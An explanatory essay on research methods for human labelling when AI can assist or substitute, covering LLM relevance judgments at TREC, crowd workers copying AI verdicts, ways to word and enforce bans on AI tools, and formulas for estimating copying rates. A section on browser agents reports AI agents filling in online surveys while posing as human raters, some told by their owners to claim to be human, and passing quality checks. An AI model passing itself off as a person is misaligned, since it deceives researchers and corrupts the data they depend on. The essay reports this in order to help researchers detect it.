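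The sharpest dispute over AI labels is in research on search engines, where people have traditionally judged which documents are relevant to a search. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that no system can score better than the answer key, so researchers can't use a key written by one model to identify a better model. Soboroff works for the institute that runs TREC but presents these views as personal.

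Suppose an old model writes the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. Graded against that key, a new model that answers all 100 correctly scores 90%, while the old model scores 100%. A person's key also limits the score, as Soboroff accepts. But if a person writes the key and gets 10 different questions wrong, the new model still scores 90% and the old one scores 80%. The person's key is no more accurate than the old model's, but it ranks the two models correctly because its errors are on different questions.

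Soboroff's argument is most convincing for labels that record what people want. At TREC, the person who made up a search topic decides which documents are relevant to it, so it would be odd to call a model a better authority. But a factual label can be wrong even when a person assigns it, as when a rater says that a bridge opened in 1932 and it actually opened in 1933. For factual labels, people are useful because they make different mistakes from the model, provided they don't make too many.

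The organisers of TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation concluded that UMBRELA, an automatic tool that uses a language model to judge relevance, could replace fully manual judging. They ranked 75 systems using UMBRELA's judgments and again using human ones, and the two rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. (Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) They also found that having people refine UMBRELA's judgments didn't bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual ones.

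Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that the high figure is due largely to weak systems that any method would rank low. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, and human and UMBRELA judgments differed on which system was better in roughly a quarter of pairs. Some of that may be noise, since people had judged only 27 searches. But developers could easily exploit an automatic key. The makers of one system deliberately ranked passages by a language model's judgments, and the system placed 5th under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under human ones.

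Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The results improved according to people, so the tool's judgments contained useful information. But UMBRELA could no longer measure the systems properly. On a standard measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, twelve systems scored above 0.95 using UMBRELA's judgments but between 0.68 and 0.72 using people's. This is probably the strongest evidence against AI-written keys, because any developer can build a good automatic judge into the system it is supposed to test.

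Critics of AI labels still accept them in some cases. Soboroff accepts them as rough training data, and as an answer key if the labelling model has information the tested systems lack, for example from training on people's judgments of the same topics. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that a labelling model might also be too expensive to build into a search engine, though Soboroff expects better hardware and smaller models to make this affordable. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) would allow AI judgments in published research if the researchers had recently checked them against real users, used several different measures and shown that the judge hadn't influenced the systems under test.

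Answer keys also matter when an AI does the grading. Krumdick and colleagues found that on questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement with experts rose from 0.16 to 0.83 when it graded against human-written answers instead of its own. On questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement between five AI judges and the experts was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed were correct. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

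Krumdick and colleagues conclude that an answer's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it, and that it is enough for people to verify a model's answers. That's reasonable for the questions in this comparison, but the comparison left out every question GPT-4o got wrong. On those questions, an expert who starts from the model's fluent wrong answer may well approve it. If the answer key is important, the expert should work out at least the final answer before seeing the model's draft.

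*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, assumes that online workers will use AI whatever the rules are. It argues that bans are probably futile because detection tools can't keep up, and that workers who obey them may fall behind those who learn to use AI well. It recommends openly building AI into the task, training workers to use it and having them audit the results. Openness helps, since a label disclosed as AI-assisted is safer than one that only looks unaided. But assisted labels still aren't independent. If bans always failed, online workers couldn't provide an independent check, and researchers would need to find one elsewhere.

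Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people decide what a good answer should contain and an AI checks which answers contain it. In the prototype, an expert reads some answers in random order with the systems' names hidden, highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each point as "must have", "should have" or "avoid". Only after this step does a model turn the note into a clear question, which the expert can edit. The expert can also preview which answers the AI would match to that question before adding it to the list.

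For the question of when the bridge opened, a local historian might require answers to include "opened in 1933" and list 1931 and 1932 as dates to avoid. An AI could then check 5,000 answers for those dates, which is easy for a model but would be tedious for people. The historian only has to write the criteria once, and does so without seeing an AI's verdict.

This seems like the most promising compromise, but Dietz describes a tool and reports no experiments with it. Reading the systems' answers could steer experts towards points those answers mention and away from anything they all leave out. Matching can also be harder than finding a date, and a matcher as lenient as GPT-4o was at TREC could accept thousands of loose matches. A person should therefore check a random sample of the matches without seeing the AI's decisions. Near the end of the process, the expert can also adjust the weights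 after seeing how the systems rank. This can expose a badly worded question, but it also lets experts change the weights until their favourite system wins, so it's safer to fix the weights on one set of searches and score the systems on another.

### Choosing by the purpose of the label

Most of these positions make sense for some labels and not for others, so it helps to start with what the label is for.

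| Purpose of the label | AI assistance that makes sense | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model or testing an automatic judge | None by default; on hard items, evidence without verdicts from a separate system | A copied error raises the score of the model that made it |
| Recording what people prefer or find useful | None before the rater submits a label | The person's own view is what the study is measuring |
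| Writing reference answers | A draft or critique, after an expert has recorded an answer | The key must be correct, and a second look can catch slips |
| Grading many answers against a fixed key | AI matching, with a random sample checked by people | The expert has already made the difficult decisions |
| Producing training data | Whatever is most accurate in a pilot, including AI labels where confidence is high | Accuracy matters more than independence, but the new model may learn the AI's errors |
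| Finding as many errors as possible in a document | Critiques and explanations, with a person confirming each error | A missed error costs more than a false alarm |

AI-assisted labels can't show how often a model is wrong, because the count depends on which errors the AI pointed out. A team that also wants an error rate needs a separate sample that raters label without AI help.

When the purpose calls for independence but the items are hard, a pilot can show whether a ban is affordable. The designer needs perhaps 100 items with trustworthy answers, including plenty that the model gets wrong. Unaided raters should label these first. If they do badly, the designer can try the following changes in order and stop when the labels are good enough:

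1. Give raters more time, better instructions and a "could not determine" option.
2. Hire people who know the subject, and put several on each item.
3. Provide evidence found by a person, or by an AI system unrelated to the model under test. Ask for evidence on both sides, and leave out reasoning and verdicts.
4. Show verdicts or explanations, and describe the resulting labels as AI-assisted wherever they appear.

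At each step, the designer should check rater accuracy separately on the items the model got right and those it got wrong. Suppose explanations raise overall rater accuracy from 75% to 80%, but lower it from 60% to 40% on the model's errors. That could be a good trade for training data but a bad one for scoring the model, because raters would now approve most of its mistakes. If even the third step leaves raters close to guessing, the designer should report that the study has no independent check on those items.

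### Assisted labels with an unaided subset

A project that needs both a large dataset and a reliable estimate of its quality can use AI-assisted labels for the whole set and unaided labels for a random subset. Dietz and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, between fully manual labels and AI labels that people have verified, to measure how much people rubber-stamp an AI's decisions.

Suppose a project has 2,000 claims and its raters work at the speeds that Si and colleagues measured. Labelling every claim with the help of an explanation takes about 34 hours. Having three other people label 200 of the claims from passages alone takes another 25. The total of 59 hours is less than the 84 it would take for one person to label every claim from passages. (The saving isn't guaranteed. In the DeepMind study, every kind of assistance made raters slower.)

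The project should draw the 200 claims at random from the full set before any labelling starts. If it chose only claims on which the AI was unsure, it would miss the AI's confident errors, as the DeepMind procedure does. The unaided raters shouldn't work on the assisted set, where they could learn the AI's tendencies. The assisted raters should label the same 200 claims without knowing which ones they are, so that the project can compare the two kinds of label.

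If the assisted labels match the AI on 94% of these claims and the unaided majority matches it on 84%, the assistance has changed people's answers. It may have corrected their mistakes or passed on the AI's. To find out, the project should have an expert who hasn't seen any of the labels judge the claims on which the two groups disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. It should then report the AI's accuracy from the unaided subset, after the expert's corrections, and never from the assisted labels. Existing formulas can also use such a subset to correct estimates from the full set.

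If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, an estimate from a subset of 200 could easily fall anywhere from 6% to 14%, even with perfect labels. A subset that size is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to rank two models that are a percentage point apart.

The quality of the unaided labels matters even more. The majority vote of the new raters in the DeepMind study was right 80.6% of the time. At that rate, about 39 of the 200 unaided labels would be wrong, compared with about 25 of the AI's, so most disagreements would come from the raters' mistakes. The money saved on the other 1,800 claims should pay for specialists, longer time limits and an expert to settle disputes in the subset. Few projects could supervise people labeling 2,000 claims, but many could bring a few raters into a room to label 200, which partly answers the objection that bans on AI are futile.

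## Writing and enforcing a ban on AI tools

An unaided subset is useful only if its raters really work unaided. Many people use AI for paid online tasks even when nobody has suggested it, and asking them to stop reduces this but doesn't end it.

### How often crowd workers use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use among online crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers, and estimated that 33–46% used a language model.

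Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then ran the task on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They first gave 168 people no instructions about AI and estimated that about a third used it. Next, they randomly divided 720 people into nine groups, with different requests and obstacles to copying. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group.

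| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request for the worker's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use AI tools with an obstacle to using them cut estimated use by almost half. Each group had only about 80 people, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

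These estimates come from a program trained to tell AI-written summaries from older human-written ones. People's own reports were much less reliable. When there was no obstacle, the direct request lowered the program's estimate by less than four percentage points, but the share of people who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Across all nine groups, 31 people left strong signs of AI use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. If a study relies on what raters report, a ban can make AI use look much rarer than it is.

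The direct request may also have lowered quality. Even among summaries the program classified as human-written, those from people who had received the request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms. Undetected AI-written summaries in the other groups could explain some of that gap, since AI-written summaries kept more key terms.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and written questions. They ran it with 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using AI.

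| Platform and version | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes, copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The Prolific percentages represent four, one and zero people, too few to show whether the length or the request made a difference. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, and it appeared even though everyone had an approval rating above 98%. However, about 41% of the first Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts.

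Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, and they wrote their rules for flagging AI use after reading the responses. The rules would miss someone who showed a chatbot a screenshot and used its answers for only a few questions, and they could wrongly flag someone who prefers to write in a separate program. A pilot with 88 students, some of whom were told to use AI, didn't solve the problem because the students behaved differently from online workers.

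The last row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others because the main rules depend on pasting, so the researchers had to judge those responses by hand. In that group, 29.4% of people answered open questions with a bare "yes" or "no" or something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam". Keystroke records were missing for 13.7%, possibly because those people had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Disabling copy and paste may have reduced AI use, but it seems to have produced many careless answers. Xu and Malkin suspect that disabling it would work better on other platforms.

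*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of whom work on language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers, so they don't measure how many answers came from AI. Of the 44, 41 had expected AI use, but ten of those 41 took no precautions, and five of those ten didn't know what to do. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

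Companies that supply raters to AI developers have the same problem. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens "all the time". Mercor, which supplied some of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. There are no published figures on how often this happens, but these accounts show that a strict ban with real penalties doesn't stop everyone.

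### Why a click is harder to check

Most of this evidence concerns written answers. Xu and Malkin counted people as AI users only if AI had helped to write at least one answer. A rater who chooses "supported" produces no text, so detectors that score the text of survey answers, such as those in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), can't be used on that rating.

Copying an AI's verdict also takes very little effort, because a rater can enter a label with one click. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people retype a chatbot's answers by hand, since it wouldn't save any time, but that reason doesn't apply to labels. If a rater photographs the bridge passage with her phone, asks a chatbot for a verdict and then chooses "supported", the study's software will record nothing unusual.

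Raters may consult AI less often for labels than for written answers, because clicking at random is quicker. In the drone survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 90.9% of the others. Every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users had probably used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest. But raters have more reason to consult AI when they face a long paper and a difficult claim.

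Planted-error items, on which researchers know an AI verdict is wrong, can help estimate how often raters copy it. The records below can discourage copying and sometimes show who did it, but none is reliable enough to use alone.

### What the records can show

When raters don't have to enter any text, the most useful trace is a record of what they copy. It can catch a rater who copies a whole claim into a chatbot, but it misses screenshots, phone photographs and browser assistants that can read the page directly. It can also cast suspicion on someone who copied an unusual word to look it up. Nearly a third of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single event is weak evidence of AI use. The record should include how much text the rater copied, to distinguish someone who copied the word "abutment" from someone who copied the claim and the whole passage.

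Veselovsky and colleagues point out that if the software blocks copying, researchers lose one of their best signs of AI use, and the people who still use AI become harder to find. This is a reason to leave copying enabled.

Keystroke records help only if the task involves typing. They can show that a paragraph appeared all at once or without any keystrokes. But dictation software might produce the same pattern, so researchers should ask raters before the study begins whether they use it.

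A tab record shows when a rater leaves the page. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged people who left at least as many times as there were written questions. It agreed with their main rules for 79.9% of people, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. The published figures imply that it flagged 42 people, including 18 whom the main rules had cleared, and missed 22 of the 46 whom the main rules had caught. People leave a page for many reasons, such as answering a message. In a study that allows searching, they have to leave the page to search, so a tab record is of little use unless it also shows where they went.

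Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 64% cited unusually fast work as a sign of it. But in the drone survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else (the difference wasn't statistically significant). A fast label is better evidence that the rater skipped some of the reading. At the fast pace that Gienapp and colleagues assumed, a 180-word passage takes 30 seconds to read, so a rater who responds after five probably hasn't read it all. She may have asked a chatbot, guessed, or spotted the right sentence at once. Looking for a pattern over many items is better than rejecting one quick label, although a rater who copies an AI verdict can easily wait before clicking to avoid looking fast.

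### Written reasons and AI detectors

Requiring a written reason for each label gives reviewers some text to examine. In the drone survey, the median answer to one open question was 31 words among suspected AI users and 12 among other respondents. Xu and Malkin also asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" About 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "circle". Questions like this are easy to add to a batch, but someone who isn't using AI may also answer "sphere".

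Automatic detectors can often mistake human writing for AI output. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models whether survey answers were AI-written. Some of the answers dated from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers could treat every flag on them as a mistake. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each flagged more than 40% of these answers, while the older GPT-3.5 flagged about 6%.

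Zhang and colleagues also tried generating AI answers to each question in advance and looking for close matches. At its strictest setting, this method flagged only 0.2% of the older answers, but also only about 2% of answers from 2023 and 2024, so it probably missed most AI use. Newer detectors may do better, but the internal rules that Cox obtained bar reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work from using AI detectors because "They are not reliable."

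Even a correct detection of AI-written text in a rater's reason may be weak evidence of how she chose the label. A rater might choose "contradicted" herself, then ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of her reason. Another might copy a chatbot's verdict and write an original reason for it. Asking raters to highlight the decisive words in the passage instead of writing a reason removes the need for grammar help, although a chatbot can find those words too.

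False accusations become a serious problem when most raters are honest. Suppose 16 of 200 raters use AI, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 13 people who used AI and 18 who didn't, so if the researchers fired everyone it flagged, they would fire mostly innocent people.

### Supervised sessions and vetted raters

The strictest option is to have raters work in a room on the study's computers, which open only the approved pages, and leave their phones outside. This prevents almost all AI use during the session. Raters shouldn't receive the items in advance, because they could read about them before the session. They should also sit apart so they don't share answers.

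Supervision is practical if the set is small. The unaided subset of 200 claims needs about 25 hours of work, so three raters in one room could finish in a little over eight hours each, spread over two days. Specialists who live far apart can share their screens on a video call, but the supervisor can't see a phone beside the keyboard and may suspect a rater who is only looking away to think. Xu and Malkin describe screen recording as a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. They also suggest that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those used in online exams.

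Researchers can also choose raters more carefully. Some platforms check identity, which helps to stop one person from running many accounts. CloudResearch, for example, requires a government ID and a matching selfie. But a verified rater can still use a chatbot. Professional vetting doesn't prevent this either, as the dismissals at Mercor show.

A better approach is to test raters in a supervised session before letting them work at home. If a rater gets 65% of items right under supervision and 95% of similar items right at home, the researchers should investigate. The improvement doesn't prove that the rater broke the ban, though, because practice can also raise scores, as it seems to have done in the DeepMind study.

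### Browser agents posing as raters

A browser agent is an AI system that can click and type on web pages by itself, so it could complete a whole batch of ratings while the account's owner does something else. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that researchers can no longer treat careful, consistent answers as a sign of good data, because agents can pass nearly all of the usual quality checks.

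Estimates of how many AI agents take part in online studies vary widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) collected 5,200 responses from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their main check flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older, simpler bots than of AI agents.

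Prolific funded this study and built the check. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the check flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a test and none of the 124 that people completed. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be 2% or 3%, so the few detections outside Mechanical Turk could all be mistakes. The test also used five known agents, so it doesn't show how well the check would catch an unfamiliar one. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that AI can complete surveys undetected, objected that outside researchers couldn't test Prolific's tool.

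Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. Some of the online failures may have come from inattentive people rather than AI agents, since people are probably more careful in person than at home. In both studies, the choice of platform made a large difference.

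Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each in early 2026. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or multiple-choice answers did, so agents are harder to detect in a task that collects only clicks. Some of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing beyond electricity and equipment, so the price of running an agent won't necessarily deter people.

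A request not to use AI may work better on agents than on people. When Xu and Malkin tested commercial agents in February 2026, Google's agent refused the survey every time. Anthropic's completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but never completed the version that asked for human answers, also in 30 attempts. Perplexity's completed the ordinary version 21 times out of 30 and the other version 7 times out of 30, and in all seven it selected an option saying it couldn't guarantee it wouldn't use AI. In the surveys they completed, the agents disclosed AI use 61 times out of 63. Rilla and colleagues found that disclosure was rare, probably because they had told their agents to claim to be human. A plain question about AI can therefore detect an agent whose owner gave it a simple instruction, but is unlikely to detect one whose owner told it to lie.

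### Wording the rule

A rule against "AI tools" leaves raters to decide what counts. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys* notes that people often use AI without realising that it undermines the data. The rule should name the tools and explain why they matter. For a task in which raters judge whether a passage supports a claim, it could read:

> We're using your labels to find mistakes that AI makes, so we need your own judgement. Please use only the passage on the screen. Don't use chatbots, AI answers in search engines, browser assistants, AI translation or writing tools such as Grammarly. Your browser's ordinary spelling check is fine. If you don't know a word, use the dictionary linked on this page. Don't copy, photograph, upload or retype any part of an item into another program or website. If you can't decide, choose "could not determine". It pays the same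 as any other label. If you use AI or see an AI answer by accident, tick the box beside the item. We'll still pay you, and we'll ask someone else to label the item.

Cox reports that the rules for people who review OpenAI contractors' work also list Grammarly and AI translation. Banning translation is fair only if raters can read the items comfortably, so a study should recruit people who know the language well.

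If a rater doesn't know what an "abutment" is, looking it up in a dictionary will make her label more accurate without making it less independent, because she still has to choose the label herself. A chatbot could also define the word, but it might comment on the claim she is rating, and nobody could check that she had asked only for a definition.

The rule against copying items covers notes and translation websites as well as chatbots. This makes the record of copying easier to interpret, because an honest rater has no reason to copy a whole passage. If the study allows searching, the rule should specify which search engines raters may use, that they should write their own search terms, and what they should do if an AI summary appears.

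Researchers should directly ask raters not to use AI. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking people to use their own words was the least effective approach. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that a warning might give people the idea of using AI, but researchers can't reasonably enforce a rule they haven't explained. Raters should agree to the rule on a separate page, with an option to say that they can't promise to avoid AI. At the end of each batch, researchers should ask raters whether they used any AI and tell them that the answer won't affect their pay. Some people will lie, so the number who report using AI is a minimum.

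### After a breach

Researchers have no settled practice for this. Among the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 57% excluded the affected answers, 27% kept them with a warning, and 14% kept them without any special treatment. About 39% rejected workers' submissions, the same share blocked workers, and 30% took no action. (They could choose more than one answer.)

If a rater in a rating study used an AI tool to label an item, it is sensible to remove the label from the unaided set, mark it as AI-assisted and give the item to another rater. Dropping the item could distort the results, because raters are probably more likely to seek help with hard items. If those items are missing, the model will look better than it is. The researchers should also check the rater's other labels and report how many breaches they found.

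Decisions about the rater need more care. If someone reports a mistake and immediately loses the job, others will stop reporting theirs. A first breach that a rater discloses should lead to a reminder, and repeated concealment can lead to removal. In either case, a person should review several kinds of evidence before acting. The rules for OpenAI projects include a similar instruction for reviewers: "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue."

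Those rules also tell reviewers not to explain why they suspect AI use, since explaining would make AI use easier to hide. That concern is reasonable, but a rater who doesn't know what the evidence is can't respond to it. Researchers can tell a rater which items look suspicious and ask how the rater worked on them without revealing the exact thresholds.

### Pay, deadlines and item length

Paying per item rewards raters who use AI. If a study pays $1 for a claim that takes four minutes to check, a rater who does the work earns $15 an hour, while one who gets a chatbot's verdict in 30 seconds can earn $120. Longer documents increase the temptation if the pay per item stays the same. At $1 per paper, someone who needs 17 minutes to read 6,000 words would earn about $3.50 an hour without AI.

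There isn't much direct evidence that changing pay reduces AI use. None of these studies compared different rates for the same work. Xu and Malkin found no increase in suspected AI use when they doubled both the survey's length and the payment, but even the longer survey took only ten minutes. Suspected AI users also took longer than other participants, so some may have wanted to save effort rather than time.

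Good hourly pay doesn't prevent AI use either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports rates above $50 an hour for some related assignments. One contractor who lost a job for using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". Another, who had trained models for several companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which a ban on AI wouldn't prevent.

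Insecure work can also leave raters rushed and tired. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI, describes a woman whose first project at Mercor paused after two days and was soon cancelled. Mercor then offered her work rating chatbot conversations, with an introductory call 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening. Worried that this project would be cancelled too, she worked until she had to sleep. The report doesn't suggest that she used AI, but someone in her position might be tempted to.

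A study can at least give raters fair pay and enough time to do the work without AI tools. It should time a few people in a pilot, set the pay for each item by its length and difficulty, and limit how long raters work in a day. It should offer no bonus for speed and set a deadline that a slow, careful reader can meet. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives people a reason to work slowly, so a fixed fee for a session of reasonable length may be a good compromise.

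### Privacy and the limits of monitoring

Monitoring can make labels worse if it measures the wrong thing. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes working for an AI training company whose software treated mouse movement as a sign of productivity. A score below 65% could restrict his access to work. He moved the mouse while he read and stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos. This is one person's experience, but a rating study with similar software would penalise raters for the careful reading it needs.

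Monitoring can also collect far more than a study needs. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the European privacy group noyb announces five complaints under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, about Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who produce AI training data. According to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints allege up to 19 trackers, which recorded data including keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research group told Reuters that someone could turn the records into a video of a whole work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces.

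Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Regulators hadn't found any wrongdoing by early November 2026.

A rating study can usually limit its monitoring to the rating page while the rater is working, and record only label times, copying and departures from the page. For copying, it can store the length of the text and whether it came from an item, without keeping anything else from the clipboard. Raters should know what the software records, who will see it and when the researchers will delete it, and they should be able to challenge decisions based on it. If a study needs stronger assurance, a supervised session on the study's own computers is less intrusive than recording everything on a rater's computer at home.

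## Testing whether the labels were independent

Records of what raters copied, typed or searched for can suggest that someone used AI, but they can't show how much the AI changed the labels. To find that out, researchers have to test the labels. They need a comparison group to tell whether raters agree with the AI suspiciously often.

### How copying changes the numbers

Suppose every item has two possible labels, such as "supported" and "contradicted". An AI gives the right label with probability a. A rater working alone gives it with probability h, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The copying rate, c, is the share of items on which she repeats the AI's label instead of judging for herself.

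When she copies, she always agrees with the AI. When she judges for herself, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement with the AI = c + (1 − c)[ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

She catches an AI error only if she judges the item herself and gets it right:

Share of AI errors caught = (1 − c)h

The table uses an AI that is right 70% of the time and raters who are right 85% of the time when they work alone.

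| | No copying | 30% copying | 60% copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a rater and the AI | 64% | 74.8% | 85.6% |
| A rater's accuracy | 85% | 80.5% | 76% |
| AI errors that one rater catches | 85% | 59.5% | 34% |
| AI errors that a majority of five raters catches | 97% | 67% | 22% |
| Agreement between two raters | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% |

If a rater copies 30% of her labels from the AI, her overall accuracy drops by less than five points, so a routine quality check on random items could easily miss the problem. But she catches only about 60% of the AI's errors, down from 85%.

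If the labels serve as an answer key, the agreement in the first row is also the AI's score. Raters' own mistakes lower that score and copying raises it. The two effects happen to cancel at a copying rate of about 17%, where the score equals the AI's true accuracy of 70%.

The figures for five raters assume that each one decides separately when to copy. Under that assumption, a majority vote stops helping once copying passes about 41%, because each rater then misses more than half of the AI's errors. If instead one rater on a fixed panel of five copies everything and the others copy nothing, the majority still catches 89% of AI errors. With two such raters it catches 61%, and with three it catches none.

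Agreement between raters is not a reliable test of independence, because it falls slightly at 30% copying and rises at 60%. Copying makes raters agree more when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, a rater who copies will often disagree with one who doesn't. If the AI were 90% accurate, 30% copying would raise agreement from 74.5% to 78.3%, which a team would probably take as a good sign.

### Estimating the copying rate

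Researchers can estimate the copying rate with planted-error items, where they know the AI is wrong. If the study shows raters an AI's verdicts, researchers can insert wrong verdicts. If the study bans AI, they can run candidate items through popular chatbots and keep those that most chatbots get wrong. They'll need to repeat this check often, because chatbot updates can fix the errors. The estimate will also be too low if some raters use a chatbot that gets the item right.

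Two similar groups then label the same planted-error items. One works under supervision without AI, and the other works under the study's normal conditions. Call their error rates u (unaided) and w (working). A working rater repeats the wrong verdict if she copies it, or if she judges the item herself and gets it wrong:

w = c + (1 − c)u, so c = (w − u) / (1 − u)

If unaided raters get 15% of the items wrong and working raters get 40.5% wrong, c = (0.405 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.30.

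With n items and one label per item from each group, the standard error of this estimate is roughly:

√[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − c)²u(1 − u)/n] / (1 − u)

For 100 items, the standard error is 0.065, which gives a 95% interval from 17% to 43%. That is enough to show that copying is a problem, but not how large a problem. Even if both groups showed the same 15% error rate, the true copying rate could be as high as 12%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 540 items. The formula also assumes that the labels are unrelated to one another. If five raters supply all 100 labels, the result may reflect those five people more than everyone the study hired.

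The same formula works on ordinary items, without planted errors or known right answers, if each group's rate of agreement with the AI replaces its error rate. The result, (0.748 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), is also 0.30. But raters agree with the AI on most ordinary items even without using it, so an equally precise estimate takes five or six times as many items.

### What can go wrong with planted errors

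In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise. Everyone judged one set of 20 messages without AI and another with labels from GPT-4. Four of GPT-4's 20 labels in each set were wrong. The copying rates in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

| | Tutors | People from Prolific |
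|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate, all items | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| Unaided error rate, items the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Error rate on items the AI got wrong, with its label shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Implied copying rate | 30% | 47% |

When people also saw GPT-4's written reasoning, the implied rates rose to 48% for tutors and 56% for people from Prolific.

The comparison must use the same kind of items for both groups. The items the AI got wrong were hard for people too, so using the unaided error rate across all items would raise the estimate of the tutors' copying rate from 30% to 51%.

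The formula also assumes that raters copy right and wrong verdicts equally often. They may not if they can read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it makes sense. In the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, the published accuracies imply that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it 52% of the time when it was right and 27% of the time when it was wrong. Researchers should therefore calculate c separately for right and wrong verdicts, because the rate for wrong verdicts determines how many errors the raters catch.

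With more than two possible labels, a rater can be wrong without repeating the AI's answer, so researchers should count how often raters repeat the AI's answer instead of how often they are wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's two candidate answers didn't significantly change their accuracy on 76 items that the AI got wrong, but they adopted wrong AI answers more often than not.

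Raters might notice the planted errors and become more careful, which would make copying look rarer than it is. Beck and colleagues found some evidence against this in their experiment on emissions tables, since the AI's accuracy on the first three tables didn't affect how people handled the next seven. Still, scattering a few planted errors through each batch is safer than grouping them together.

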